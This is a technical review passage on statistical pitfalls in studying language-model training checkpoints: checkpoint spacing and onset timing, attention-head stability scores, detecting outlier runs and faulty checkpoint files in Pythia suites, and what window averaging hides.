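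A researcher who defines the onset as the first checkpoint above some threshold can report only steps at which the program saved the model. Take four invented runs:

| Run | True onset | Recorded onset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 980 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,020 | 2,000 |
| C | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| D | 1,950 | 2,000 |

The true onsets in runs B and D are 930 steps (almost two billion tokens) apart, but their recorded onsets are the same. The true onsets in runs A and B are only 40 steps apart, but their recorded onsets differ by 1,000 steps. Checkpoint spacing can therefore hide or exaggerate variation between seeds, depending on where the onsets fall relative to the checkpoints.

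The records do put limits on the difference. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the recorded onsets of two runs, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ the last saves before them. The true onsets $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ then satisfy

$$P_1 - T_2 < \tau_1 - \tau_2 < T_1 - P_2.$$

For two runs recorded at 2,000, the true difference can be anything up to 1,000 steps in either direction.

Identical records from nine runs limit the plausible spread in onset more than identical records from two. If the true onsets follow a normal distribution centred on step 1,500 with a standard deviation of 200 steps, the probability that all nine fall between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is 89%. It drops to 40% with a standard deviation of 300 steps and to 3% with 500. Identical records would therefore be good evidence against a spread of 500 steps, but they could easily occur with one of 200 or 300. Variation is hardest to detect when the average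 onset is in the middle of the gap, as assumed here. If the average were close to step 1,000, even a small spread would put some runs on either side of that step.

Rivière and Trott report where the largest change occurred, which is slightly different from an onset. The interval from step 1,000 to 2,000 is about twice as long as the one before it, so a steady rise could show its largest change there even if it began much earlier. Trott's onset measure largely avoids this because it divides each change by the change in the logarithm of the step, and the two intervals are nearly equal on that scale. Trott then averages the onset over a range of thresholds. The result can fall between two saves, but it is still an average of saved steps and contains no information about what happened between them.

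A checkpoint that falls within the rise can give a finer estimate of when a head formed. Suppose one run scores 0.20 at step 1,000 and another scores 0.35, and both reach 0.70 at step 2,000. On a straight line between the checkpoints, the first run reaches 0.45 at step 1,500 and the second at about step 1,290. But this assumes that both heads develop gradually. If each forms within 50 steps, a straight line can't be used to estimate when it formed.

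Trott's correlation of 0.99 puts a rough limit on how much the timing can differ between runs. Eleven of the 16 checkpoints are at or before step 512, where the curves are still low. The paper lists step 1,000 twice, and there are 16 checkpoints only if the second mention should be another step, perhaps 2,000 or 10,000. Suppose two runs both score 0.10 at the first eleven checkpoints and 0.80 at the last four, and differ only at step 1,000. If one run scores 0.10 at that step and the other 0.80, their correlation is still 0.86. If they score 0.30 and 0.60, it is 0.97. A correlation of 0.99 allows a difference of about 0.17, or about 240 steps if the whole rise takes 1,000. The curves therefore rule out very large differences in timing, at least if the rise is gradual, but they don't establish that the heads form at the same step.

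The problem is milder for later events, because a gap of 1,000 steps is small relative to the training so far. But if two mechanisms form between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the checkpoints can't show which formed first.

Repeating the first 2,000 steps of the nine 14M runs, and saving a checkpoint every 50 steps, would test this directly. The nine repeats together would take about an eighth of the compute of one full run. Hardware differences might make the new runs drift slightly from the originals, but measuring the spread between seeds doesn't require exact copies.

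### Comparing whole attention patterns

Tests for one function don't cover heads that do something else. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all heads by their attention patterns in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models. Twenty-four were small models with two, four or eight layers, and each configuration had 50 runs of two billion tokens each. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters), with five runs of nine billion tokens for each version.

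They calculate a *stability score* for each head $h$ in one run, the anchor $m$:

1. They give the anchor and a second run, $n$, the same prompt, and compute the cosine similarity between the attention weights of head $h$ and those of a head $g$ in the same layer of run $n$. This similarity is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they never put weight on the same position.
2. They average the similarity over a set $P$ of 100 prompts.
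3. They repeat this for every head in that layer of run $n$ and keep the highest average.
4. They average these best matches over all the other runs.

With $N$ runs, the score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\left(A_h^{m}(p),\,A_g^{n}(p)\right).$$

For example, suppose a layer has three heads. If the anchor head has average similarities of 0.35, 0.82 and 0.40 with the heads of a second run, and 0.55, 0.50 and 0.48 with those of a third, its score is the mean of the highest value from each run, (0.82 + 0.55)/2, or about 0.69. The heads' numbers don't affect the score. Two anchor heads can also have the same best match, so a run with two previous-token heads may appear to match a run with only one.

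In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layers. Most configurations with eight or twelve layers had a similar dip around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

Heads that form in different layers in different runs seem to explain only a small part of the dip. The score allows matches only within a layer, so it would fall if the same heads formed in neighbouring layers, as in the 14M Pythia runs. Bali and colleagues tested this by letting each head match any head in the other run. The scores increased only slightly and the trend stayed much the same. The best match for most heads was at the same depth, though matches in neighbouring layers were more common in the middle of the model.

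### The missing chance level

It is hard to say how low a score of 0.70 is, because Bali and colleagues give no chance level. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so any two heads have some similarity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the similarity between a perfect previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n}{n}}.$$

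Against a head that always attends to the first token, the previous-token head has a similarity of $2/n$.

| Prompt length in tokens | Previous-token and even attention | Previous-token and first-token attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Choosing the best match then raises the score further. Suppose, for illustration, that similarities between unrelated heads average 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of eight would average about 0.63, and the best of sixteen about 0.69. Bali and colleagues attribute the higher cross-layer scores to the larger number of candidates. The same effect may also help explain why the gap between layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with eight.

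The table also suggests another explanation for one of their results. Stability fell sharply when they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more variable interactions between tokens. But the similarity between two heads whose roles are fixed but different also falls over that range, so some of the decline could be an arithmetic effect of prompt length.

A high score is also hard to interpret. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. If all the heads in layer 1 have nearly the same pattern in every run, each will match almost perfectly with any head it is compared to. A useful baseline would be a head's best match among the other heads of the same run. If that were also close to 1, the score of 1.0 would show that the layer behaves consistently, but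 not that individual heads have counterparts.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* uses a different kind of control, comparing per-token attention values between models on different documents. The values agreed closely when the models read the same document, but agreement fell to 0.02 when the documents differed, so it depends on the text. A similar control for the stability score would compare two runs on different prompts of equal length. Any remaining similarity would come from position alone.

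### Depth, weight decay and importance

A missing baseline matters less when the two sets of models being compared have the same number of heads and the same prompts. Bali and colleagues trained half of their configurations with Adam, a standard rule for updating parameters, and the other half with AdamW, here set to also apply *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. AdamW clearly raised the stability scores in the deeper models and in all models with only attention layers. Shallow models with the usual additional layers gained little. Validation loss hardly changed.

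They suggest that weight decay helps by keeping the parameters from growing, and layers with larger query parameters (which help determine where a head looks) tended to be less stable. The correlation between query parameter size and stability was −0.84 for the eight-layer, eight-head model trained with Adam. The correlations for the eight two-layer configurations are uninformative, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

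Part of the gain with AdamW might instead come from more even attention. Smaller parameters tend to make attention more even, and two heads with even attention have a similarity of 1 whatever their role. The same-run baseline could separate the two explanations, since more even attention would also make heads more similar to their neighbours within a run.

The effect of weight decay is easier to isolate in the small models than in GPT-2 small. According to the appendix, the small models used the same learning rate with Adam and AdamW, but GPT-2 small used 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW. Because the learning rates differ and there were only five runs with each optimiser, it is unclear how much of the difference in GPT-2 small comes from weight decay.

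Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. In deeper layers, removing a less stable head tended to hurt predictions more than removing a stable head in the same layer. If this result holds, the heads that are most interesting to study would also be the hardest to find again in another run. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and noisy, as expected when a layer with eight heads provides only eight data points.

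The stability score compares fully trained models, so it doesn't measure when heads formed. Two heads with nearly identical final patterns may have formed thousands of steps apart. If two runs match poorly at the end, they may never have had corresponding heads, or they may have had them at step 5,000 and lost them later, just as functions moved from one head to another in the 160M model that Tigges and colleagues followed. Computing the score between PolyPythias runs at every checkpoint, with a chance level for each layer, would show which happened.

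## How can outlier runs and outlier checkpoints be recognised?

The 410M PolyPythias runs with seeds 3 and 4 went badly wrong during training, and an estimate of seed variation at that size depends heavily on whether it includes them. Single checkpoints can also be abnormal, either because the model itself changed briefly or because the file or the evaluation is faulty.

### The two 410M runs

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers in final accuracy on the four benchmarks where every model size beats chance. For each benchmark and size, they standardised the accuracies of the ten runs,

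$$z_i = \frac{a_i-\bar a}{s},$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy of run $i$, $\bar a$ is the mean of the ten runs and $s$ is their standard deviation. They called a run an outlier if its $z$ lay more than 2 from zero, and report that only 410M seeds 3 and 4 met this criterion. These were also the only two runs with loss spikes, sudden rises of the training loss. Fifty runs contain 1,225 possible pairs, so this match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

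A comparison of predictions singles out the same two runs. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, computed the log-probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 texts. They then estimated the KL divergence between two models from the distance between their lists of values:

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j) \approx \frac{\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2}{N}.$$

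Here $N$ is the number of texts and $q_i$ is model $i$'s list after subtracting the averages over texts and over models. Most of the final 410M models were about 0.12 bits per byte apart, with a standard deviation of 0.007 across pairs. Seeds 3 and 4 were much further from all the others. This method works even if the models don't beat chance on any benchmark, and an outlier produces a large distance in every pair that includes it.

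### How one bad run can hide another

With only ten runs, the two-standard-deviation rule is less sensitive than it looks, because a bad run also shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. Suppose nine runs have the same accuracy and the tenth is lower by $d$. The bad run is then $0.9d$ below the mean, and the sample standard deviation is $d/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32d$, so its $z$ is −2.85 however large $d$ is. In general, the $|z|$ of a single outlier among $n$ runs can be at most $(n-1)/\sqrt n$.

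A z-score cutoff of −2 can miss two equally bad runs out of ten. If the other eight runs score the same and these two score $d$ lower, each of the two is $0.8d$ below the mean and the standard deviation is $0.42d$. Their z-score is therefore −1.90 however large $d$ is, even if both models have collapsed completely.

These limits assume a standard deviation calculated with $n-1$ in the denominator. The spread of the published PolyPythias scores suggests that theirs was calculated with $n$, which would raise the limits to 3.00 and 2.00. Even then, two of ten runs can't both be more than two standard deviations below the mean on the same benchmark. So if the rule flagged both 410M runs for low accuracy, it must have flagged them on different benchmarks.

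The paper's numbers make this doubtful. It lists one value per 410M run as "regression coefficients", but these are probably predicted average $z$-scores, because there is one for each run and they add up to zero. The value is −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight runs. The variance of these averages is 0.98, and it would be 1 if every run had the same $z$ on all four benchmarks. Seed 3's $z$-score therefore can't be far from −0.57 on any benchmark, and would not reach −2.

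A second discrepancy is that Van der Wal and colleagues report no outliers at the other four sizes. Those sizes provide 160 comparisons (40 runs on four benchmarks), and if scores were normally distributed, we would expect about four to six to exceed the limit by chance. The description of the rule in their paper is probably incomplete.

Seed 3 is still abnormal, but seed 4 masks it. If we drop seed 4 and standardise the other nine scores again, seed 3 falls to −2.78, close to −2.83, the lowest value possible with nine runs.

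A rule based on medians finds both at once. The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their own median, and multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normal data. A common rule flags any value for which

$$|y_i-\operatorname{median}(y)| > 3 \times 1.48 \times \mathrm{MAD}.$$

For the ten 410M scores, the median is 0.405 and the MAD is 0.07, so the limit is 0.31. Seeds 3 and 4 exceed it, at 0.98 and 3.2 from the median, and every other run is within 0.12. Predicted scores vary a little less than measured ones, so the limit for measured accuracies would be somewhat wider.

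### Loss spikes

The training program logs the loss at every step, so spikes are visible even between checkpoints. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents the training of an open language model, compares each loss value with recent values using a robust $z$-score and counts scores above 5 as spikes. This threshold has to be higher than one for comparing ten runs because the program makes the comparison hundreds of thousands of times.

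*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which last longer and can push benchmark results close to chance. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a five-step spike has a 0.5% chance of including one, so most narrow spikes will leave no outlier checkpoint.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports "irreversible steps" in the loss, after which further training did not bring it back down. Changing an optimiser setting helped.

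*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) offers an explanation of that setting's role. Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its past squared gradients (a gradient is the slope of the loss for that parameter). When gradients become small, this average shrinks and the updates grow relative to the gradients. With a typical decay factor of 0.999 per step, 1,000 steps of near-zero gradients reduce the average to 37% of its earlier value, which makes the update for a given gradient about 1.6 times as large. Training becomes unstable when the updates are too large for the curvature of the loss. In a transformer of about 10 million parameters, a measure of this instability matched all seven observed spikes.

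A bad batch alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause a loss spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites earlier work in which replaying the same batches from other checkpoints did not reproduce the spikes, and it distinguishes a spike's immediate trigger from the instability that makes a model susceptible to it. Ordinary PolyPythias seeds differ in both initial parameters and batches, so it is unclear which of the two made seeds 3 and 4 outliers. Training a model with seed 3's initial parameters and another run's batches would test this directly.

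The timing of spikes is also hard to predict. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same detector to a newer set of models, and in its 32-billion-parameter model only 52% of spikes occurred in that period, not far from the 40% expected if they were spread evenly. The size of the gradient was little help in predicting them.

### Training maps

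Van der Wal and colleagues also found signs of trouble in the parameters, using a *training map*, which describes a run as a path through a few discrete states. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* to study how seeds affect training.

They first reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics of the parameters, such as the average size of the weight matrices and the spread of their singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions). They then fitted a *hidden Markov model* to the resulting sequences. This model assumes that each checkpoint $t$ is in some unobserved state $s_t$, that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each state produces statistics $x_t$ from its own normal distribution:

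$$P(s_t=k \mid s_{t-1}=j)=\pi_{jk}, \qquad x_t \mid s_t=k \;\sim\; \mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Fitting the model estimates the transition probabilities $\pi_{jk}$ and the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of each state. Each checkpoint is then assigned to a state. The states have no predefined meaning, so "State 2" is just a group of checkpoints with similar statistics.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 40 random seeds for each main task. In small transformers learning addition modulo 113, some runs went directly from the first state to the last, while others went through one or two extra states and took thousands more epochs to generalise. They call an optional state associated with slower learning a *detour state*. For an ordinary image classifier, all 40 runs followed the same path. When they removed two stabilising components from the classifier, the runs split into a fast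 branch that converged in about 3,500 steps and a slow one that took about 7,300. Such a split can therefore be a sign of unstable training.

For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues used five states at every size. The maps were straight paths from state 0 to state 4, except for 410M seeds 3 and 4. Those two runs entered state 2 early, jumped to state 4 without passing through state 3, and later returned to state 0. Van der Wal and colleagues call such a return to an earlier state a "fork", a term the earlier work uses for any branching of the map. The jump coincided with a wider spread of singular values, and the later transitions coincided with a sharp fall in that spread and in benchmark scores.

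The two runs left the usual path long before their scores fell, but someone watching them live would not have had this map, because the model was fitted to complete runs, including the outliers' later collapse. Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict final performance from partial runs, and needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) for a reliable prediction.

The paper is inconsistent about when the states change. The text puts the first transition around step 1,000, the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the last around step 100,000. Its table gives these average steps:

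| Size | State 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M, without seeds 3 and 4 | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

The two middle transitions thus come between steps 18,000 and 73,000, well after the usual attention heads form. Anyone who relied on the text could easily link them to the wrong mechanisms. Even without the outliers, the first 410M transition has a spread of 22,600 steps around its average of 18,000, so some of the eight "stable" runs must have changed state much later than others.

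### What an R² of 0.99 means for ten runs

The 410M training maps reportedly predict final performance with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The regression predicts a run's average $z$-score from the number of checkpoints the run spends in each of the five states. The five counts always add up to 154, so at most four predictors are free.

Four predictors can explain a lot about ten runs by chance. If $p$ predictors have nothing to do with a normally distributed outcome, the expected $R^2$ for $n$ runs is

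$$\frac{p}{n-1} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44.$$

The $R^2$ of 0.75 for the 14M models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because irrelevant predictors would produce an $R^2$ at least that high about 9% of the time. Hu and colleagues recommend interpreting such coefficients only when the regression is statistically significant, but van der Wal and colleagues give no p-values for these regressions.

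The $R^2$ of 0.99 mostly reflects one run, even though it is far above 0.44. Based on the predicted scores, a variable that marks seed 4 would give an $R^2$ of about 0.9, and adding one for seed 3 would raise it to about 0.98. Any statistic that is unusual in the same two runs would predict the scores almost as well. The result supports a link between abnormal parameters and poor final accuracy in these two runs, but it is weak evidence that training maps can rank the other eight.

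Van der Wal and colleagues also used hidden Markov models fitted to smaller sizes to assign states to the 410M checkpoints. The $R^2$ was 0.96 or 0.97 with those fitted to the 31M, 70M and 160M runs, but 0.18 with the one fitted to the 14M runs, so the states transfer across most sizes. However, the regressions were fitted to the 410M runs' own final scores, so no score was predicted from the smaller runs alone. Leaving out seed 4, or predicting each run from the other nine, would be a harder test.

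### What can make a single checkpoint look wrong

An odd value at one checkpoint of a healthy run has four main explanations, which predict different results for a few simple checks:

| Cause | Training loss near that step | Parameters | Repeated measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss spike | Rises sharply | May be unusually far from the previous checkpoint's | Same odd value |
| Damaged or mislabelled file | Normal | Very far from both neighbours' or identical to another checkpoint's | Usually the same odd value |
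| Evaluation fault | Normal | Normal | Changes with the software, number format or inputs |
| Real brief change | Often normal | Usually normal | Same odd value, and related metrics move too |

The easiest check is to repeat the measurement, ideally with other software and on other inputs. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes four released models that failed to load because of a fault in the loading code, not in the checkpoints. Sometimes a few inputs account for a jump. When Kishino and colleagues looked for texts whose log-probability changed erratically between checkpoints, the most erratic was a meaningless string of repeated symbols. They removed the 300 most erratic of their 10,000 texts, and removing more hardly affected the divergence between checkpoints.

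A real but brief change is the hardest explanation to confirm, because confirming it requires more checkpoints around the odd value. A dip of 300 steps has a 30% chance of including one of the usual checkpoints, and can never include two. *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides a finer record of one 160M run, with a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000, then every 200 steps to step 10,000. A 300-step dip would include about six checkpoints in the first period. This run can show whether such dips occur in models of this kind, but not whether a particular dip in another run was real.

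### A median rule for checkpoints

The median rule also works for checkpoints. Take seven invented accuracies from neighbouring checkpoints: 0.51, 0.52, 0.50, 0.31, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.54.

1. The median is 0.52.
2. The distances from it are 0.01, 0, 0.02, 0.21, 0.01, 0 and 0.02, and their median, the MAD, is 0.01.
3. The limit is 3 × 1.48 × 0.01, or about 0.044.
4. The value 0.31 is 0.21 from the median, so the rule flags it. No other value is more than 0.02 away.

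A rule of three standard deviations misses the same value. The mean is 0.49 and the sample standard deviation is 0.080, so 0.31 is only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule cannot flag any value in a set of seven, because none can be more than $6/\sqrt7 \approx 2.27$ sample standard deviations from the mean. The rule needs at least eleven values to flag one.

The median rule fails when the metric rises quickly. If a head's scores are 0.10, 0.11, 0.10, 0.12, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.71, the median is 0.12 and the limit is about 0.09, so the rule flags the last three checkpoints, when the head has just formed. Comparing each value with the median of a five-checkpoint window centred on it avoids this. The window around 0.70 contains 0.10, 0.12, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.71, which have a median of 0.70. In the accuracy example, 0.31 is still 0.21 below the median of its window. However, a real change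 that lasts three checkpoints looks like part of the trend.

If more than half of the values are identical, the MAD is zero and the rule flags every value that differs from the median. A MAD from seven values is also very imprecise, so the rule will flag healthy checkpoints more often than the normal distribution suggests. Even if the noise level were known exactly, a limit of three standard deviations would flag an average of about 0.4 healthy checkpoints in a curve of 154. A flag is therefore a reason to inspect a checkpoint, but does not by itself justify deleting it.

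### Faulty checkpoints in public suites

Researchers have found several faulty or suspicious files in the original Pythia suite. One is the checkpoint from step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model. Kishino and colleagues found that its parameters were abnormally far from those at steps 115,000 and 117,000. They suspected that the file had not been saved properly and left it out.

The second large distance, between steps 116,000 and 117,000, makes a lasting change in the model unlikely. If the run had moved at step 116,000 and stayed there, those two checkpoints would be close together. Comparing steps 115,000 and 117,000 directly would be a further test. According to Kishino and colleagues, the squared distance between checkpoints late in this model's training grows roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.83, so over 2,000 steps it should be about $2^{0.83} \approx 1.8$ times its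 usual value over 1,000. A ratio near 1.8 would suggest that the run carried on normally and that only the file for step 116,000 is wrong.

A single bad checkpoint can affect many results. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, test how well the last five changes in a model's parameters predict the change over the next five checkpoints. Each prediction involves seven checkpoints, so with a method like this, one bad checkpoint would be used in seven predictions.

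The 2.8-billion-parameter model has had more widespread problems. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* traces five generations of published files and finds faults in the last three. In one of these, every checkpoint is a copy of the final checkpoint from an earlier generation, so a plot of any metric would be a perfectly flat line.

The fault in the fifth generation of the standard version is harder to spot because it depends on the file format. Some files contain the same model at every step. The others, which split each checkpoint into several parts, contain the checkpoints of the model trained on the deduplicated Pile, so a researcher who loaded them would get a plausible learning curve for the wrong model. According to the page, EleutherAI, which publishes Pythia, is fixing the files.

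The deduplicated model may be mislabelled as well. The page's author restarted its training on both versions of the corpus, and the standard Pile consistently gave results closer to the published checkpoints. For a 70M control model, the deduplicated Pile gave the closer match, as that model's label implies. The author describes this evidence as convincing but not conclusive.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) also reports the 2.8B problem and recommends computing a hash for every checkpoint. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Checking file sizes and confirming that the files load would not have revealed the copies. Comparing hashes within one run would still miss the 1B file at step 116,000, whose contents are unlike those of its neighbours, and the split 2.8B files, which all differ from one another. Finding those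 requires measuring parameter distances and comparing with other runs.

Software that converts a trained model into a format for publication can also introduce errors. *Plumbline* (2026) found 61 faults in language-model training, ten of which were conversions that altered the checkpoint. In such cases the training log looks normal, but the published file does not match the trained model.

Missing files are less dangerous because they are obvious. Kishino and colleagues could not find three of the 410M PolyPythias checkpoints: seed 2 at step 111,000, seed 6 at step 88,000 and seed 9 at step 40,000. According to the discussion *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, a maintainer uploaded the missing checkpoints for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model after users reported gaps.

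### When to leave something out

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to set exclusion criteria before seeing the results, never exclude a run because of its outcome, report how many runs they excluded, and show results with and without those runs if the difference matters. These rules work well for faulty files. Judging by its parameters rather than the metric under study, the 1B file at step 116,000 is probably not the model from that step. Leaving a gap is better than filling it with the average of the neighbouring checkpoints, which would make the curve look smoother than the data justify.

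A checkpoint inside a loss spike is different because it records a state the model was actually in. Leaving it out can be reasonable in a study of how a head normally develops, but not in a study of how stable the head is. In the invented accuracy series, leaving out 0.31 raises the mean from 0.49 to 0.52 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.080 to 0.014. Readers need both versions to see that nearly all of the apparent noise comes from one checkpoint.

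Kishino and colleagues excluded 410M seeds 3 and 4 and gave their reasons, which included the divergence between runs. Their figure of 0.12 bits per byte therefore describes the typical difference between runs that trained normally, and it underestimates the difference between two runs picked at random. Excluding the two outliers also lowers the standard deviation of the predicted 410M accuracy scores from about 1 to 0.07. The standard deviation of the measured scores would fall somewhat less, but a paper that reported only the figure without the outliers would badly understate how much the seed can matter.

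Sometimes the developers have already excluded the outlier checkpoints. After wide, harmful spikes during K2-V2's training, its developers returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued from there. The "clean" run in *K2-V2* joins only the checkpoints that led to the final model, so its loss curve leaves out the abandoned stretches. To measure how often training went wrong, readers have to count the spikes in those stretches as well.

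## When does averaging over several checkpoints help, and what does it hide?

Ordinary noise remains even after faulty checkpoints are left out. The usual remedy is a *window average*, the mean of a metric over several neighbouring checkpoints of one run. It requires no extra training and smooths the curve, but it doesn't remove differences between seeds, and it blurs any change that is quick compared with the window.

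### How much variation a window removes

Suppose a researcher averages a metric over $w$ checkpoints in each of $S$ runs to estimate the mean curve for a configuration. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation between seeds and $\sigma_e$ that of the checkpoint noise. If the trend is flat across the window, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{S\,w_{\text{eff}}},\qquad w_{\text{eff}}\approx w\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

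Here $r$ is the correlation between the errors at neighbouring checkpoints, and the formula assumes that it shrinks to $r^2$, $r^3$ and so on as the gap grows. The effective number of checkpoints, $w_{\text{eff}}$, is how many independent checkpoints would reduce the noise equally well. With a seed deviation of 0.04 and a checkpoint deviation of 0.03, the formula gives:

| Runs | Checkpoints per run | $r$ | $w_{\text{eff}}$ | Calculation | Standard deviation |
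|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | √(0.0016 + 0.0009) | 0.050 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | √(0.0016 + 0.0001) | 0.041 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 3 | √(0.0016 + 0.0003) | 0.044 |
| 5 | 1 | – | 1 | √(0.00032 + 0.00018) | 0.022 |

Averaging checkpoints within a run cannot remove seed variation, because they all share that run's deviation. Averaging infinitely many checkpoints from one run would still leave an error of 0.040, while averaging five runs with one checkpoint each reduces it to 0.022. Averaging nine independent checkpoints in each of the five runs lowers the error only slightly more, to 0.018.

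Averaging over checkpoints helps when the question is about one particular run, such as whether its induction head has formed by step 20,000. The run's deviation from other seeds is then part of what the researcher wants to measure rather than error, so averaging nine independent checkpoints cuts the error from 0.03 to 0.01.

It is often unclear how many independent checkpoints a window is worth. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) derive a similar formula for averages of model parameters, with the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between all pairs of checkpoints in place of $r$. They argue on theoretical grounds that checkpoints billions of tokens apart are effectively uncorrelated, but they did not measure the correlation. Even with $\bar\rho = 0.1$, nine checkpoints are worth only $9/(1+8\times0.1) = 5$ independent ones, and if $\bar\rho$ stayed at 0.1 in longer windows, no window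 would be worth more than ten.

Error from using a fixed set of inputs may not average out either, because it can shift every checkpoint of every run together. A shared error of 0.02 would raise the total error for five runs with nine checkpoints each from 0.018 to 0.027. Noise from randomly sampling answers does average out if each checkpoint gets fresh samples.

A smoothed curve also looks more reliable than it is. Neighbouring five-checkpoint means share four checkpoints, so even pure noise gives them a correlation of 0.8, and the smoothed noise forms slow waves that can resemble phases of learning. Estimating the noise from differences between neighbouring smoothed values gives $\sigma_e/5$, but the true error of each mean is $\sigma_e/\sqrt5$, more than twice as large.

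### Averaged scores in comparisons between models

Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging leads to better decisions. They trained models on 25 corpora and measured *decision accuracy*, the share of corpus pairs that ranked in the same order with 60-million-parameter models as with 1-billion-parameter models. The score was bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes.

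For the average score over 30 tasks, decision accuracy was 68.9% using only the final checkpoint of each model. Averaging the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised it to 71.3%. Averaging checkpoints for only the small models gave 70.7%, so most of the gain came from averaging those.

The gain of 2.4 percentage points is only about seven pairs, since 25 corpora form 300 pairs. The pairs are also not independent, because each corpus appears in 24 of them. The gain was much larger with each task's usual score, such as accuracy, where the figure for the 30-task average rose from 62% to 77%. This fits the earlier finding that such scores fluctuate more between checkpoints than bits per byte does.

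According to the paper's text, averaging improved decision accuracy on all but two tasks, but the full results for bits per byte show more exceptions. With both sides averaged, decision accuracy fell on six tasks: ARC Easy, MMLU Pro, SocialIQA, PIQA, CommonsenseQA and BBH. The largest fall was 0.9 points, or about three pairs, on SocialIQA.

MedMCQA and all eleven mathematics and programming tasks showed no change. Averaging in new scores would probably have changed the order of at least one pair on the eleven tasks. Perhaps only one checkpoint per model had scores for these tasks, leaving nothing to average.

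A second test used a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to small models to predict a larger model's score. Heineman and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. They report that averaging the small models' last five checkpoints lowered the prediction error on 20 of 30 tasks. The error rose on SocialIQA, PIQA, MMLU, AGI Eval, TriviaQA, MedMCQA, WinoGrande, DROP, HumanEval and GSM Symbolic P1, and was unchanged to two decimal places on ARC Easy.

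Most of the increases were small, but on GSM Symbolic P1, a harder variant of a set of math word problems, the error rose from 27 to 84 percentage points. Judging by the relative errors, the large model scored about 15% and the formula predicted about 99%. On BBH and DROP, the error stayed above 30 points with or without averaging. Averaging can reduce noise in the points that a formula is fitted to, but it can't help much if the formula extrapolates badly.

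In their last test, on stopping training early, Heineman and colleagues checked whether the order of partly trained 1-billion-parameter models matches their order at the end of training. An exponential moving average of each curve, which gives newer checkpoints more weight, predicted the final order better than a single checkpoint at almost every step. A moving average lags behind a rising curve, but that does little harm here because all the models are at the same step and their averages lag by similar amounts. The lag does matter when a researcher wants to find out when a mechanism forms.

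### The delay at a sudden rise

The table shows how common averages change a noise-free metric that jumps from 0 to 1 between two saved checkpoints. Save 0 is the first checkpoint after the jump. The exponential average weights the newest value by 0.2 and the previous average by 0.8.

| Save | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
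| Mean of this save and the four before it | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
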